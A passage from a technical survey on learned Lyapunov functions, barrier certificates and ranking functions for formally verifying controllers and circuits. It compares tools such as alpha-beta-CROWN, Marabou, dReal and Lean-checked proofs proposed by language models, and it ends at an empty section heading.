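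The verification times leave out training. Training and verifying the full-state controller took 1.51 hours in total with certified training, compared with 1.24 hours with the older method, so the benefit in that case is a larger region. The shorter check would still help someone who verifies the same controller repeatedly, perhaps with different thresholds.

For the controller with sensor readings, much of the speedup comes from reusing the training boxes, not only from the weights. Without the boxes, the verifier needed more than 12 hours, compared with 8.9 hours for the older controller. This doesn't show that certified training made the networks harder to verify, because the region was also far larger.

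Li and colleagues report that certified training makes the quadrotor 5 times faster to verify. That figure matches the 2024 version, in which verification took 11.5 minutes and alpha-beta-CROWN started from scratch. The region was already 16 times larger in that version, so reusing the boxes may account for much of the further drop in verification time to 49 seconds.

For systems with two state variables, verification in the 2024 version took about half a minute with either method, much of it start-up overhead, while the certified regions grew by 9% to 107%.

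The quadrotor proofs also may not establish convergence. In the 2024 experiments, Shi and colleagues followed Yang and colleagues in setting κ, the fraction by which V must fall at each step, to zero for this system. The condition then requires only that V not rise, which keeps every trajectory inside the region but does not by itself prove that the drone settles at its target.

### Why the way of splitting matters

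The 2024 version also tested two simpler ways to choose the boxes for the full-state quadrotor. One used a fine grid from the start and never split its boxes. The other split unproved boxes, but always along the longest side.

| Choice of boxes | Boxes at the end | Proved, all boxes | Proved, boxes that may contain states with V < ρ | Final proof | Volume of the sublevel set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
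| Split where the loss falls most | 34.1 million | 88% | 87% | yes | 54.39 |
| Fixed grid | 64.9 million | 99.95% | 38% | no | 0.08 |
| Split the longest side | 20.5 million | 90% | 56% | no | 0.0095 |

Most of the fixed grid's proofs do not show that V decreases, although the grid scores best when all boxes are counted. A box passes without any decrease in V if V is above ρ everywhere in it, so the learner can prove nearly every box by raising V until almost nothing is left inside the sublevel set. Giving L_size a larger weight did not fix either alternative, because training then failed to converge and gradient searches found many counterexamples.

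Splitting the longest side probably works badly here because the coordinates have different scales. The domain extends 0.75 from the equilibrium in each position but 4 in each linear velocity, so the first cuts all split velocities, whether or not that improves the bound. The loss-based rule measures the benefit of each cut directly, but it requires evaluating twelve candidate halves for each box.

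In the successful run, the learner split most often where at least one coordinate was close to its equilibrium value and V tended to be small.

### When a zero loss is already a proof

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* removes the separate verification step altogether. Its loss for a barrier certificate B adds three terms:

- max(0, ε − the guaranteed lower bound of B on the unsafe states);
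- max(0, the guaranteed upper bound of B on the initial states);
- max(0, ε + the guaranteed upper bound of ∇B·g), summed over pieces that cover the border B = 0.

If the sum is zero, B meets all the conditions for a strict barrier certificate, so training can stop with a proof.

The border moves whenever the weights change, so the program must find it again in every iteration. It cuts the domain into pieces, bounds B on each piece, and discards the pieces where these bounds rule out B = 0. Each piece is a zonotope, such as a parallelogram, which is the set of points formed by adding to a centre any linear combination of fixed vectors with coefficients between −1 and 1.

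One example is the system x' = −x on the interval from −3 to 3, with B = x² − 2, initial states |x| ≤ 1 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 2. The first two terms of the loss are zero for small ε. If the program cuts the domain into intervals of length 0.5, only the interval from 1 to 1.5 and its mirror image can contain the border. The rate of change of B is −2x², which is at most −2 on both intervals, so the third term is also zero and the proof is complete. Without cuts, the only piece is the whole domain, which includes x = 0, where the rate is zero. The third term then stays at ε even though B is a valid certificate.

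The experiments cover 13 benchmarks with up to nine state variables. Training succeeded from all ten random initialisations on every one of them. The comparison with Fossil, the tool that alternates between training and an SMT solver, is more mixed:

| Benchmark | State variables | Nonlinear layers in B | Set-based training | Fossil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s |
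| Darboux | 2 | 1 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s, 90% of runs |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 1 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Peruffo | 4 | none | 0.5 s | 9.9 s |
| Peruffo | 6 | none | 3.1 s | 12.2 s, 70% of runs |
| Peruffo | 8 | none | 1.0 s | 47.7 s, 80% of runs |
| Ratschan | 9 | none | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |

In the paper's results, Fossil was faster on four of the 13 benchmarks, all with two or three state variables, although the paper describes it as consistently slower. On the Exponential benchmark, set-based training needed about 1,800 passes on average, while Fossil usually succeeded in its first round. PRoTECT, a sum-of-squares tool, was fastest on one planar polynomial system, at 0.3 seconds, but its time on the Peruffo systems rose from 0.8 seconds with four variables to 68 seconds with eight.

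Set-based training used a linear certificate B for all six benchmarks with more than three state variables, which is where the method looks strongest. A linear B has a flat border and a constant gradient, so the bounds that usually cause trouble are easy to compute. On the four-dimensional Peruffo system, linear candidates succeeded in every run. Networks with one nonlinear layer succeeded in 40% to 90% of runs, depending on how the program split the domain, and networks with two succeeded in only 30% to 50%. These results therefore don't show that the method scales to deep networks in many dimensions.

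Finer pieces help when B is nonlinear. On the Lyapunov benchmark, networks with one nonlinear layer never succeeded with the coarsest cuts and always succeeded with the finest. The paper shows that the computation per iteration is proportional to the number of pieces and quadratic in the width of the network. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially if the program cuts along every coordinate. In the experiments on systems with six or more state variables, the program cut along only two coordinates.

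### Soundness when the verifier guides the search

In both methods, the learner is not independent of the verifier, because the verifier's bounds determine the direction of the search. Verification is still sound as long as the bounds are valid for the final weights.

Set-based training does not check the weights again after training, so it matters which weights it returns. Its published algorithm computes the loss, updates the weights, and then tests whether the loss was zero. With plain gradient descent this order is harmless, because the gradient is zero when every loss term is satisfied with a margin. But the experiments use Adam, whose momentum from earlier steps can move the weights even when the gradient is zero. An implementation therefore has to return the weights from before the last update.

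Training on the verifier's bounds also makes errors in the bounding software more dangerous. Suppose a faulty rule gives too low an upper bound for some combination of weights. Gradient descent on the bound would tend to move towards that combination, whereas a learner that trains on sampled states would reach it only by chance. In their 2024 experiments, Shi and colleagues used the same library, auto_LiRPA, to compute bounds for both training and the final check, so the final check might repeat such an error.

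Their loss allows a quick test for such errors. For every box, the guaranteed bound Ē(b) must be at least as large as the violation E(a(b)) that the gradient search found there. If it is smaller by more than rounding error, the software has a bug. For small systems, one can also check the finished candidate with a different kind of verifier.

### Memory, loose early bounds and bias

In the 2024 quadrotor run, the training set grew from 46,336 boxes to 34.1 million. Each box has twelve numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each of six coordinates, so the final set occupies about 1.6 gigabytes in single precision. This is manageable, but a system with twelve state variables would need about 10¹⁵ boxes at the same average resolution, or roughly 100 million gigabytes. The number also varied widely among two-dimensional systems, from 69,000 boxes for the pendulum with a strong motor to 7.6 million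 for path tracking with strong steering. For higher-dimensional systems, Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on hidden units, as verifiers for image classifiers do.

Early in training the boxes are large and the bounds are loose, so the loss penalises many candidates that satisfy the condition. The learner can respond by shrinking the sublevel set, as it did with the fixed grid. L_size and well-chosen splits counteract this, but they add settings to tune for each system.

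Certified training also favours candidates that suit its own bounding method. In the example with w, reducing w from 4 to 0 helps bound propagation but not an exact mixed-integer solver, which gets −0.1 for every w. In a larger network, the learner may give up part of a valid region because the linear bounds are loose there. A candidate trained this way is also not necessarily easier for dReal or a sum-of-squares program to verify. It therefore makes sense to choose the verifier before training, and to reserve counterexample-guided training for verifiers that provide no useful gradient.

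## Certified controllers and safety systems built this way

Most robots can't measure their full state. The planar quadrotor that took 8.9 hours to verify has to estimate its state from a few distance readings, so its proof has to cover the controller, the observer that produces the estimates, and the Lyapunov function together.

### Stability from sensor readings

Yang and colleagues trained all three together for two systems. In the first, a motor balances a pendulum upright, and the controller measures only the angle. The motor's torque limit is mgl/3, where mgl is the torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum when it is horizontal. With this limit, the motor can hold the pendulum still only within 19.5 degrees of upright. In earlier work on the pendulum, the controller received the full state and could apply a torque of up to 8.15 mgl, enough to lift the pendulum from any position.

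In the second system, the quadrotor must keep a constant height using a lidar, a laser distance sensor. Six rays point towards the ground, spread over 54 degrees, with a range of 5 metres. Each reading is the height divided by the cosine of the ray's angle from the vertical, cut off at the range limit, so sum-of-squares programming can't handle it directly. Over flat ground the readings don't depend on the sideways position, so the system tracks only height, tilt and their rates of change. With the four estimation errors, the proof covers eight variables.

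For linear systems, the best controller needs only the estimated state. This isn't guaranteed for nonlinear systems, so Yang and colleagues also gave the controller the raw sensor reading, which helps it distinguish states that share the same estimate. They added a loss term for the observer's error in predicting the next state, because training easily diverged without it. The networks are small, with two or three layers of eight units each, and the Lyapunov function V is quadratic. Alpha-beta-CROWN verified the pendulum system in 94 seconds.

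The quadrotor's certified region is small. It lies within a box that allows the height to be off by 10 centimetres, the tilt by 36 degrees and the estimated height by 5 centimetres. The controller can work far outside the certified region: in one simulation, the quadrotor recovered from a 50-centimetre error in its estimated height. The proof assumes that only the starting state and the first estimate are uncertain, so it does not cover lidar noise, wind or an inaccurate model of the drone.

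Certified training has since made verification faster and the region about 1.9 times as wide in each of the eight directions. The number of dimensions has grown less. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov stability benchmark that still uses a planar quadrotor. The alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network so that ReLU is the only nonlinear operation in the problem. Proofs for this benchmark therefore apply to the ReLU approximation, not the original equations.

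Yang and colleagues also ran their verifier on controllers trained with the code of *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*. Verifying the cart-pole controller took 129 seconds, compared with 448 seconds for the original mixed-integer verifier. For the six-dimensional aircraft, they found a mistake in the original code. The check should have excluded only a small cube around the equilibrium, where all six coordinates are below 0.1 in absolute value, but it excluded every state where any one of them was. The excluded states make up 47% of the box and include all nearly level flight. The 13-hour aircraft result is therefore not a valid certificate, and training no longer succeeded when the original team corrected the region.

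### Docking a spacecraft in stages

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, using rewards for good outcomes. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) starts from controllers trained this way to dock one spacecraft with another. The spacecraft's state is two position coordinates and two velocities. It must reach a square 0.7 metres wide around its target without exceeding a speed limit of about 0.2 metres per second, which rises slightly with distance from the target.

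Network size was a poor predictor of safety in simulation. A controller with two layers of 64 units kept to the speed limit in all 4,000 trials, while one with two layers of 200 units broke it in 8% of them. Most of the controllers needed 50 steps or more to dock, so a verifier that followed whole trajectories would have to analyse at least 50 linked copies of the network, whereas with a certificate it has to analyse only one step.

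The certificate combines a Lyapunov function with a barrier certificate. For some constants α > β and ε > 0, it requires that

- V(x) ≤ β at every initial state;
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state;
- V falls by at least ε in one step from every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β.

V starts at or below β and keeps falling until the spacecraft reaches the goal, so the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state. Since V also has a lower bound, it can't fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal. The proof doesn't guarantee that this happens quickly. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, so V could take ten million steps to fall from 1 to 0. Only the simulations indicate that docking is quick.

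The verifier is Marabou, which is sound and complete for ReLU networks. The spacecraft's equations of motion are linear, so the whole check is piecewise linear. The training and verification loop changes both V and the controller, so the certified controller is a modified version of the one that reinforcement learning produced.

At first, 25 runs of this loop across five starting regions, with a limit of 12 hours per run, produced only one certificate, for the smallest region. Mandal and colleagues then fixed V by hand at −10 in the goal region and 1.2 in the unsafe region, and used the network only outside those regions. This ensures that the condition on unsafe states holds automatically and that the step into the goal always lowers V. With this change, all five runs succeeded for starting positions within 2 metres of the target along each axis. Two of five succeeded for 3 metres, and none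 for 4 or 5.

To go further, they split the task into stages. Suppose V₀ certifies a controller that docks from within 3 metres. A second controller for starting positions within 5 metres doesn't have to dock. It only has to bring the spacecraft into the set V₀ ≤ β, where the first certificate applies. Its own certificate V₁ therefore needs to decrease only outside that set. In operation, a simple rule runs the second controller until the spacecraft enters the set, then switches to the first. Further stages extend the chain in the same way:

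| Starting positions, per axis | Stages | Total time for training and verification | Successful runs of the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 3 m | 1 | 1.0 hours | 2 of 5 |
| within 4 m | 2 | 1.6 hours | 5 of 5 |
| within 7 m | 3 | 2.5 hours | 5 of 5 |
| within 11 m | 5 | 5.7 hours | 5 of 5 |

The times are sums of the fastest of five runs at each stage, so they understate the computation. The staged proof still covers 13 times the area of the largest single certificate, and the later stages were more reliable than the first. However, someone has to choose the intermediate regions, and Mandal and colleagues leave a general rule for this to future work.

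### Filters that correct unsafe actions

The certificates described so far each apply to one controller, but a safety filter can protect a system under any controller, including a human operator or an untested network. It changes a proposed action only if necessary, and then as little as possible.

The filter relies on a control barrier function B, whose safe states are those with B(x) ≥ 0. Suppose the dynamics are x' = f(x) + g(x)u, as for many robots whose inputs are forces or torques. At every state with B(x) ≥ 0, some allowed input u must satisfy

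∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αB(x),

where α is a positive constant. The left-hand side is the rate of change of B. B may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It stays at or above B(x(0))·e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

The learner trains B offline, and the verifier proves that a suitable input exists at every safe state. During operation, the filter receives a proposed input u₀ and solves

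minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to the condition above and the limits on u.

The current state is known, so f, g and ∇B are fixed numbers and the condition is linear in u. This makes the problem a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times per second. The offline proof guarantees that the program always has a solution.

Suppose a trolley is at distance d from a wall, with velocity v (negative towards the wall) and an acceleration u between −1 and 1. While it moves towards the wall, let B = d − v²/2, the distance that would remain after full braking. The rate of change of B is v(1 − u). With α = 1, d = 1 and v = −1, B is 0.5 and the condition becomes −(1 − u) ≥ −0.5, or u ≥ 0.5. If the driver proposes u = 0, the filter applies 0.5 instead, but it leaves a proposal of 0.8 unchanged. At d = 0.5 and the same velocity, the condition requires full braking, and the trolley stops exactly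 at the wall.

The more obvious choice, B = d, fails. At d = 0.1 and v = −1, B changes at a rate of −1 whatever the input, but the condition requires a rate of at least −0.1. The quadratic program therefore has no solution in this state, and the trolley hits the wall. A verifier would find this state before anyone used the filter.

The proof is harder than for a fixed controller in one respect, because it must account for the best available input at each state. But the condition is linear in u, so if each input has its own lower and upper limits, its best value is always at one of them.

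Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check trained tanh networks in this way. They compute linear bounds on the gradient of B, replace the dynamics with a linear approximation plus a guaranteed error range, and combine the two with McCormick bounds. They divide the domain into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts, rather than boxes, and cut the longest edge where the bounds are inconclusive. The same bounds can refute a candidate, because any state where even the most favourable bound violates the condition is a counterexample.

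All six benchmarks passed. On two with networks of 64 + 64 units, bound propagation took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820. On two others dReal timed out, while bound propagation took 25 seconds for one and 145 for the other, whose network had 128 + 256 + 128 units. The number of regions the verifier has to examine can affect run time more than the size of the network does. The slowest run took 36 minutes with a network of only 64 + 64 units, because the verifier had to examine three million regions, compared with about 9,000 for the largest network.

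Four of the six systems have no control input, so for them B is an ordinary barrier certificate, and the results provide less evidence about safety filters than the paper's title suggests. The other two are a planar system and the cart-pole, which is the largest of the six, with four state variables. The proof applies only while the system stays inside the checked domain. For the cart-pole, that domain ends at a tilt of 30 degrees, but the safety requirement concerns only the cart's position. Unless B is also negative near the 30-degree limit, the pole could tip past it, and the proof would no longer apply.

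If a certificate's conditions can't be proved offline, they can be checked at run time. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) verifies them only for a short period ahead of the current state and repeats this as the system moves, without needing to know future control inputs. In a satellite rendezvous example, the monitor detected violations of a ReLU control barrier function with little extra computation. This method checks far fewer states than an offline proof, but an operator can't know before launch whether the monitor will raise an alarm, so the system also needs a safe response to one.

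### Bounding the probability of failure

Gusts of wind or noisy components can make it impossible to guarantee safety. A supermartingale certificate bounds the probability of failure instead. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected future value is never above its present value.

Suppose V is a nonnegative supermartingale along the system's random trajectories, with a value of at most 1 at the start and at least 100 at every unsafe state. If we stop each trajectory when it first becomes unsafe, the expected value of V stays at most 1. If the system becomes unsafe with probability p, this expected value is also at least 100p, so p can't exceed 1%. This bound can't be improved in general, because a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin and plays until the total is 0 or 100 reaches 100 with probability exactly 1%.

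In continuous time, a common model is the stochastic differential equation

dX = f(X)dt + g(X)dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller steps. With one state variable, the expected value of V changes at the rate

f·dV/dx + ½g²·d²V/dx².

The second term appears because random movement in both directions raises the average of a function that curves upwards. For f = −x, g = 0.5 and V = x², the rate is −2x² + 0.25. This is positive near the origin, so V can't be expected to fall to zero. The goal must therefore be a region, such as |x| ≤ 0.7.

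If the system starts with |x| ≤ 1 and states with |x| ≥ 10 are unsafe, the argument above with V = x² proves that the system reaches the goal before an unsafe state with a probability of at least 99%. Using V = x⁴ instead raises this bound to 99.99%, because its expected rate of change, −4x⁴ + 1.5x², is also negative outside the goal, and V is at least 10,000 at the unsafe states. A learner can therefore improve the guarantee by finding a better certificate, without changing the system.

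Earlier neural certificates of this kind treated time as discrete steps, so they gave no formal guarantee for systems that move continuously. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, train a network V as a continuous-time certificate for a given controller. The verifier uses interval arithmetic to bound V and its expected rate of change on boxes. It often had to split the boxes because the second derivatives make the bounds on the rate much looser than those on V.

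The experiments covered a pendulum with a neural controller and a two-dimensional version of geometric Brownian motion, a process often used in financial models. Each verification took 15 seconds on average for the pendulum and 21 seconds for the Brownian motion. Training needed about 3 verifications for the pendulum and 11 for the Brownian motion before the certificate passed.

The paper also claims a lower bound on the probability that the system stays in the goal region forever once it gets there. This claim can't be right for the pendulum. The theorem assumes a disturbance that vanishes at the equilibrium, but the pendulum's random disturbance has constant strength, so a long enough run of pushes in one direction will eventually drive it out of any bounded region. The argument for reaching the goal before an unsafe state does not need that assumption.

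### Ranking functions for hardware

Computer scientists use ranking functions to prove that programs terminate. A ranking function assigns a value to each program state, and if that value falls at every step and can't fall forever, the program must stop. Abate treats ranking functions and Lyapunov functions as instances of one method, which also covers invariants, the counterpart of barrier certificates for programs.

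*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to digital circuits. One example is a buffer that repeatedly fills from 0 to 7 packets and then empties. The designer wants to prove that it will always become full again. A suitable ranking function is the number of clock cycles until the buffer is next full, plus one. Its value falls from 14 just after the buffer starts to empty to 8 when it is empty and 1 when it is full. If the buffer never became full again, the value would have to fall by one in every cycle forever, which is impossible.

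The value then jumps from 1 back to 14. The proof permits this because it only has to rule out runs that break the requirement, and in such a run the buffer is never full again after some point. For more complicated requirements, a standard tool builds a small state machine that recognises the forbidden runs. The ranking function then depends on the states of both the circuit and this machine. The function must never rise, and it must fall whenever the machine passes through certain marked states, which every forbidden run would pass through infinitely often.

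The learner simulates the circuit from random states and trains a network with hidden layers of 8 and 5 units. The program then rounds the network's weights to whole numbers so that the SMT solver Bitwuzla can check the network together with the circuit. The solver looks for a single clock cycle that violates the conditions. If there is none, the proof covers runs of any length. Because both the circuit and the network use whole numbers, the proof doesn't need a numerical tolerance, unlike dReal's.

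Giacobbe and colleagues tested their neural tool on 194 tasks, with a limit of five hours each. It solved 180, while a leading commercial tool solved 156 and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57. The tasks are variants of only ten designs, so the totals depend heavily on the choice of designs. On a VGA display controller, the neural tool got stuck in training and solved none of the ten tasks, while the commercial tool solved all of them. On a serial transmitter, the existing tools finished in under a second, while the neural tool took a few minutes. Using both kinds of tool would therefore be more useful than using either alone.

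Verification took longer than training in 97% of the tasks, and only four tasks needed retraining after a counterexample. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, extends the method from proving that something eventually happens to proving that something bad never happens.

### Dimensions reached, and tests on real machines

| System | What the proof establishes | State variables | Verifier | Time |
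|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle only (Yang and colleagues) | convergence | 4, including estimation errors | alpha-beta-CROWN | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor with lidar (Yang and colleagues) | stability | 8, including estimation errors | alpha-beta-CROWN | 8.9 hours, later 0.8 |
| Spacecraft docking (Mandal and colleagues) | reaches the goal safely | 4 | Marabou | 5.7 hours with training |
| Control barrier functions (Vertovec and colleagues) | a safe input always exists | 2 to 4 | bound propagation | 2 seconds to 36 minutes |
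| Random disturbances (Neustroev and colleagues) | probability of reaching the goal safely | 2 | interval arithmetic | 15 to 21 seconds per check |
| Digital circuits (Giacobbe and colleagues) | an event keeps recurring | whole-number registers | Bitwuzla | up to 5 hours |

The control examples have fewer state variables when their conditions involve more derivatives. The proofs with four and eight variables for the pendulum, spacecraft and quadrotor need no derivatives, because they compare values of V at successive steps. Control barrier functions need the gradient, and the largest example has four variables. The conditions for continuous random disturbances also need second derivatives, and both examples have two variables. With so few systems, this pattern could partly be chance, but it is consistent with bound propagation's difficulty with products and derivatives.

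None of the four control papers in the table reports an experiment on a physical machine, but learned safety filters have run on real robots. *ORN-CBF* (2025) tests one on a ground robot and a small Crazyflie quadcopter. On the ground robot, the filter ran 200 times per second on the robot's own computer, using networks trained only on synthetic data. In ten experiments with random obstacles, it did significantly better than methods that plan ahead by optimisation. The quadcopter avoided obstacles using four laser distance sensors, although the computation ran off the vehicle. These runs show that such a filter is fast enough and can cope with real sensors, but they don't prove that it is safe in every state.

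The circuit proofs are closer to a real product because engineers generate the physical circuit from the same kind of code that the solver checks, but the ten designs are common patterns from the literature rather than commercial chips.

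## Language models as proposers and proof assistants as checkers

Most of the learners described so far output the weights of a network. A language model can output a formula instead, and this changes what can be proved. Take the system x₁' = −x₁³ − x₂², x₂' = x₁x₂ − x₂³. Cao and colleagues list it among systems that an earlier neural pipeline certified with dReal on a disc of radius 10, leaving out a smaller disc of radius 0.1 around the equilibrium. But for V = x₁² + x₂² the mixed terms cancel, and

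V' = −2(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴).

This line proves convergence from every state in the plane, with no excluded disc and no tolerance. A verifier that splits a bounded domain into boxes couldn't prove this directly.

Finding the form of the formula is hard because gradient descent can tune the numbers in it but can't replace a square with a logarithm. A learner that writes formulas must therefore learn which terms tend to suit which dynamics.

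### Training pairs made backwards

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, treated the search as a translation problem. Their transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads the equations of a system as a sequence of symbols and writes a Lyapunov function as another sequence. To train it, they needed a large number of solved examples, which are easiest to make backwards. They chose V first and built a system around it:

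1. Generate a random V that has its only minimum at the origin and grows without limit in every direction.
2. Compute −∇V, the direction in which V falls fastest, and multiply each component by a random non-negative function.
3. Add random motion at right angles to ∇V, which doesn't change V.
4. Simplify the equations so that they don't reveal V.

For example, V = x₁² + 2x₂² has the gradient (2x₁, 4x₂). The vector (−4x₂, 2x₁) is at right angles to it. Multiplying this vector by x₁ and adding it to −∇V gives

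x₁' = −2x₁ − 4x₁x₂, x₂' = −4x₂ + 2x₁².

Along trajectories, V' = −4x₁² − 16x₂², although nothing in the equations points to this V.

Without the third step, the model would only have to learn to integrate −∇V. Scaling the perpendicular vectors to length one would also make the task too easy, because the factor 1/‖∇V‖ would then appear in the equations. Some of the random multipliers in the second step can be zero, so the method guarantees only V' ≤ 0, which proves stability but not always convergence.

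### Testing the transformer, and a later retest

A model trained on such pairs might learn only to reverse the procedure that generated them and fail on other systems. Alfarano and colleagues therefore also tested it on random polynomial systems for which a sum-of-squares solver had found a Lyapunov function. The model had up to 50 guesses per system and succeeded if one was verified. After training on a million backward-generated polynomial systems, it solved nearly all new systems of the same kind and 73% of those the solver had solved.

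The model scored lower, at 35%, on a second solver-generated set, where V only had to be non-negative. Adding 300 examples of this type to the million training examples raised the rates on the two sets to 83% and 89%. The backward method had apparently left gaps in the training data that a few examples could fill.

On random polynomial systems with two to five equations, the best model found a verified Lyapunov function for 10.1%, compared with 0.7% for the program findlyap. Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so it is hard to tell from these figures how many solvable systems either method misses. The model also solved 12.7% of random non-polynomial systems, but for those dReal checked the inequalities only in a ball around the origin, which doesn't prove global stability. The model found a non-polynomial Lyapunov function for x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, the stable system that has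 no polynomial one.

A later comparison was less favourable. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, gave each tool 300 seconds per system and put all candidates through the same checks. They used 600 systems from the three random families of Alfarano and colleagues:

| Tool | Polynomial systems accepted (of 400) | Non-polynomial systems accepted (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81 | 60 |
| findlyap | 92 | not supported |
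| SOSTOOLS | 174 | not supported |
| SLyM | 218 | 108 |

Alfarano and colleagues wrote findlyap as a Python counterpart to the Lyapunov search in SOSTOOLS, but SOSTOOLS itself solved almost twice as many systems. That gap can't fully explain the reversal, because findlyap also beat the transformer here. The choice of test systems and the time limits probably matter too. The transformer's remaining advantage is that it can handle non-polynomial systems.

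### Terms from the model, coefficients from an optimiser

In many of the failed cases, the transformer's terms were suitable but its coefficients were wrong. When Fu and colleagues kept the terms and recomputed the coefficients by convex optimisation, the number of accepted systems rose from 141 to 263.

Their own method, SLyM, uses a small language model only to propose a list of terms, such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². A convex program then chooses coefficients that minimise violations at up to 2,000 sampled states, and a separate validation step checks the result. This is the combination suggested earlier for the terms ln(1 + x²) and y², although SLyM could not propose that function because its building blocks don't include logarithms.

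If none of the model's 50 lists leads to an accepted function, a local search adds, removes or swaps terms. Fu and colleagues ran this search on extra training systems and used its successes to train the model further. SLyM found accepted functions for 92 of 109 systems from the control literature, compared with 68 for SOSTOOLS.

Some accepted candidates passed numerical checks without a formal proof, so 326 is not a count of proved Lyapunov functions. The test also doesn't take into account the size of the region of attraction. For x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂, SLyM found V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², which is much shorter than the published eight-term polynomial. Both satisfy the inequalities on the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.2, but the largest sublevel set of the shorter V inside this disc covers only 58% of it.

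*A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) uses mixed-integer optimisation instead of a language model to search among formulas, and builds the expression from sampled trajectories. The paper classes transformers as local search because they don't solve the search problem to global optimality.

### Barrier certificates from language models

In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, Ren and Zhao (2026) apply the backward method to safety. They choose a polynomial B, build a system by combining −∇B with motion perpendicular to ∇B, and place the initial states near the minimum of B and the unsafe states near its maximum on the boundary of the domain. A language model fine-tuned on such examples then proposes B for new systems. The safety condition multiplies B by an unknown polynomial λ. Once the model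 has fixed B, only λ and the sum-of-squares multipliers remain unknown, so the verifier solves a convex problem.

In *BarrierBench*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) prompted general-purpose models instead of training one. Their benchmark has 100 systems with one to eight state variables, and 68 of them also need a controller. One language-model agent looks for a similar system that has already been solved, and another uses it as an example when proposing a certificate. A third agent checks the proposal at 5,000 random states and then calls an SMT solver. Failures go back to the proposer, which first adjusts the coefficients and later changes the terms.

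| Model | Solved with a single prompt | Solved with the full loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 90 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 | 46 |

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49 systems on the loop's first attempt, which Taheri and colleagues credit to the retrieved examples. The examples may have helped partly because systems in the benchmark resemble one another. Cao and colleagues kept only 32 of the benchmark's 100 systems when they reviewed it for their own collection. In 54 of the others, feedback cancelled the nonlinear terms or the additional states made little difference, and 13 were close variants of another system.

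The verifier agent could also replace functions such as sine with Taylor polynomials. Unless someone bounds the error, the proof applies only to the approximated system. At x = 2.5, for instance, sin x is 0.60 but x − x³/6 is −0.10.

### From a formula to a list of proof obligations

LLM2Cert, the system of Cao and colleagues, does not allow such replacements. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol proposes both the certificates and the Lean proofs, and a fixed program controls what happens to them:

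1. The model writes a formula for V or B, and for the controller if the system needs one.
2. The program turns the formula into a list of proof obligations, one for each condition in the relevant theorem. The candidate and the obligations then stay fixed until the check ends.
3. A screen evaluates the obligations at about 5,000 sampled states. If it finds a violation, the model receives the counterexample and proposes a new candidate.
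4. A router sends each obligation either to SMT solvers, which have 30 seconds, or to Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written as code.
5. If the solvers time out or return "δ-sat", which is inconclusive, the obligation also goes to Lean. The model writes a proof, Lean reports any errors, and the model revises it, for up to six rounds or 15 minutes.

The model may write only the proof and supporting lemmas, so it can't make the proof easier by changing the statement. The program also rejects proofs that contain placeholders or rely on non-standard axioms. Each system gets at most five candidates and 40 minutes in total.

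### An example that the solvers left open

One of the test systems is

x₁' = x₂ + u₀, x₂' = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁,

with both inputs limited to between −1 and 1. Trajectories start within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The domain is the whole plane. The model proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²),

where B ≥ 0 marks the safe states. This leads to four obligations:

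- The inputs respect their limits. They do, because x/(1 + x²) always lies between −½ and ½.
- B ≥ 0 at every initial state. Its smallest value there is 0.64.
- B < 0 at every unsafe state. These states are all at least 1.82 from the origin, so B is below −2.3.
- B' > 0 wherever B = 0.

The solvers cvc5 and Z3 proved the first three obligations. The fourth contains a cosine, which Z3 and Yices don't support. dReal supports it but requires bounded variables, and cvc5 ran out of time. The fourth obligation therefore went to Lean.

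The model's proof starts from the identity

B' = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (−1.4 + 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

The border is the unit circle, so x₁² and x₂² are at most 1 and add up to 1. The first two terms are then at least x₁² and x₂², so their sum is at least 1. The third term is at least −0.7, because |x₁x₂| ≤ ½ on the circle and the factor in brackets is at most 1.4 in absolute value. The last term can't be negative, so B' ≥ 0.3.

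The first two attempts failed over details of the Lean code. The first cited a lemma about cosine without its full name, and the second passed an argument to a lemma incorrectly. Lean accepted the third attempt.

dReal could probably have handled the query if the program had bounded both coordinates between −1 and 1. dReal needs a bounded domain, and every state with B = 0 already satisfies these bounds, so adding them would not change the problem. The inequality itself was not the obstacle, because B' is at least 0.3 on the circle, far above dReal's tolerance of 0.001.

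### What each verifier contributes

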